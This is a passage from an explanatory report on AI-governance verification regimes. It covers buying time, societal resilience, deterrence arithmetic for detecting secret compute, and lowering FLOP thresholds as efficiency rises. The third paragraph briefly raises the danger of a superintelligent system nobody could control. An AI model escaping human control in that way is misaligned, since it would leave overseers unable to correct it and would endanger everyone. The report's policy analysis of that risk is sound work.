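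Buying time is a more realistic aim for partial mechanisms than permanent prevention. A regime that held for only four years could still be very valuable if governments used the time well. Fist and colleagues include resilience among their seven areas for action, meaning technologies that help society withstand and recover from disruption by AI. For instance, a secret model that had found thousands of software flaws would be much less useful to its owner if other countries had already repaired most of them.

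Such preparation also makes cheating easier to deter, because it reduces what a state can gain by it. Suppose a state would at first gain four times as much from a secret project as it would lose by being caught. The verifier then needs a detection probability above 80 per cent to deter cheating. If better defences cut the gain until it equals the loss, a probability above 50 per cent is enough. A regime could therefore remain effective for a while even as its chance of finding hidden chips declined, provided defences improved fast enough.

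Better software and vaccine stockpiles would help against a rival's cyberattacks or engineered diseases, but they might do little against a superintelligent system nobody could control. For that danger, the extra time is useful mainly for research on how to build such systems safely, and people disagree about how much a few years would achieve. Gan assumes in the model that one year of safety research at the normal pace cuts the later risk by almost two-thirds. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks current research is too immature to solve the problem soon, would expect a much smaller reduction.

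Governments that wanted to gain time could build regular reviews into the agreement to compare the latest estimates of efficiency with what the verifier could still detect. They could then lower the threshold, tighten the search or prepare for the agreement to end. If efficiency improved threefold each year, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have to fall to 10^24 in about two years to keep covering the same capability. But Barnett warns that nobody can yet measure exactly when restraint stops being possible, and governments may recognise the point only after they have passed it. He recommends that they start tracking chips and developing monitoring technology now, while both are still relatively cheap.
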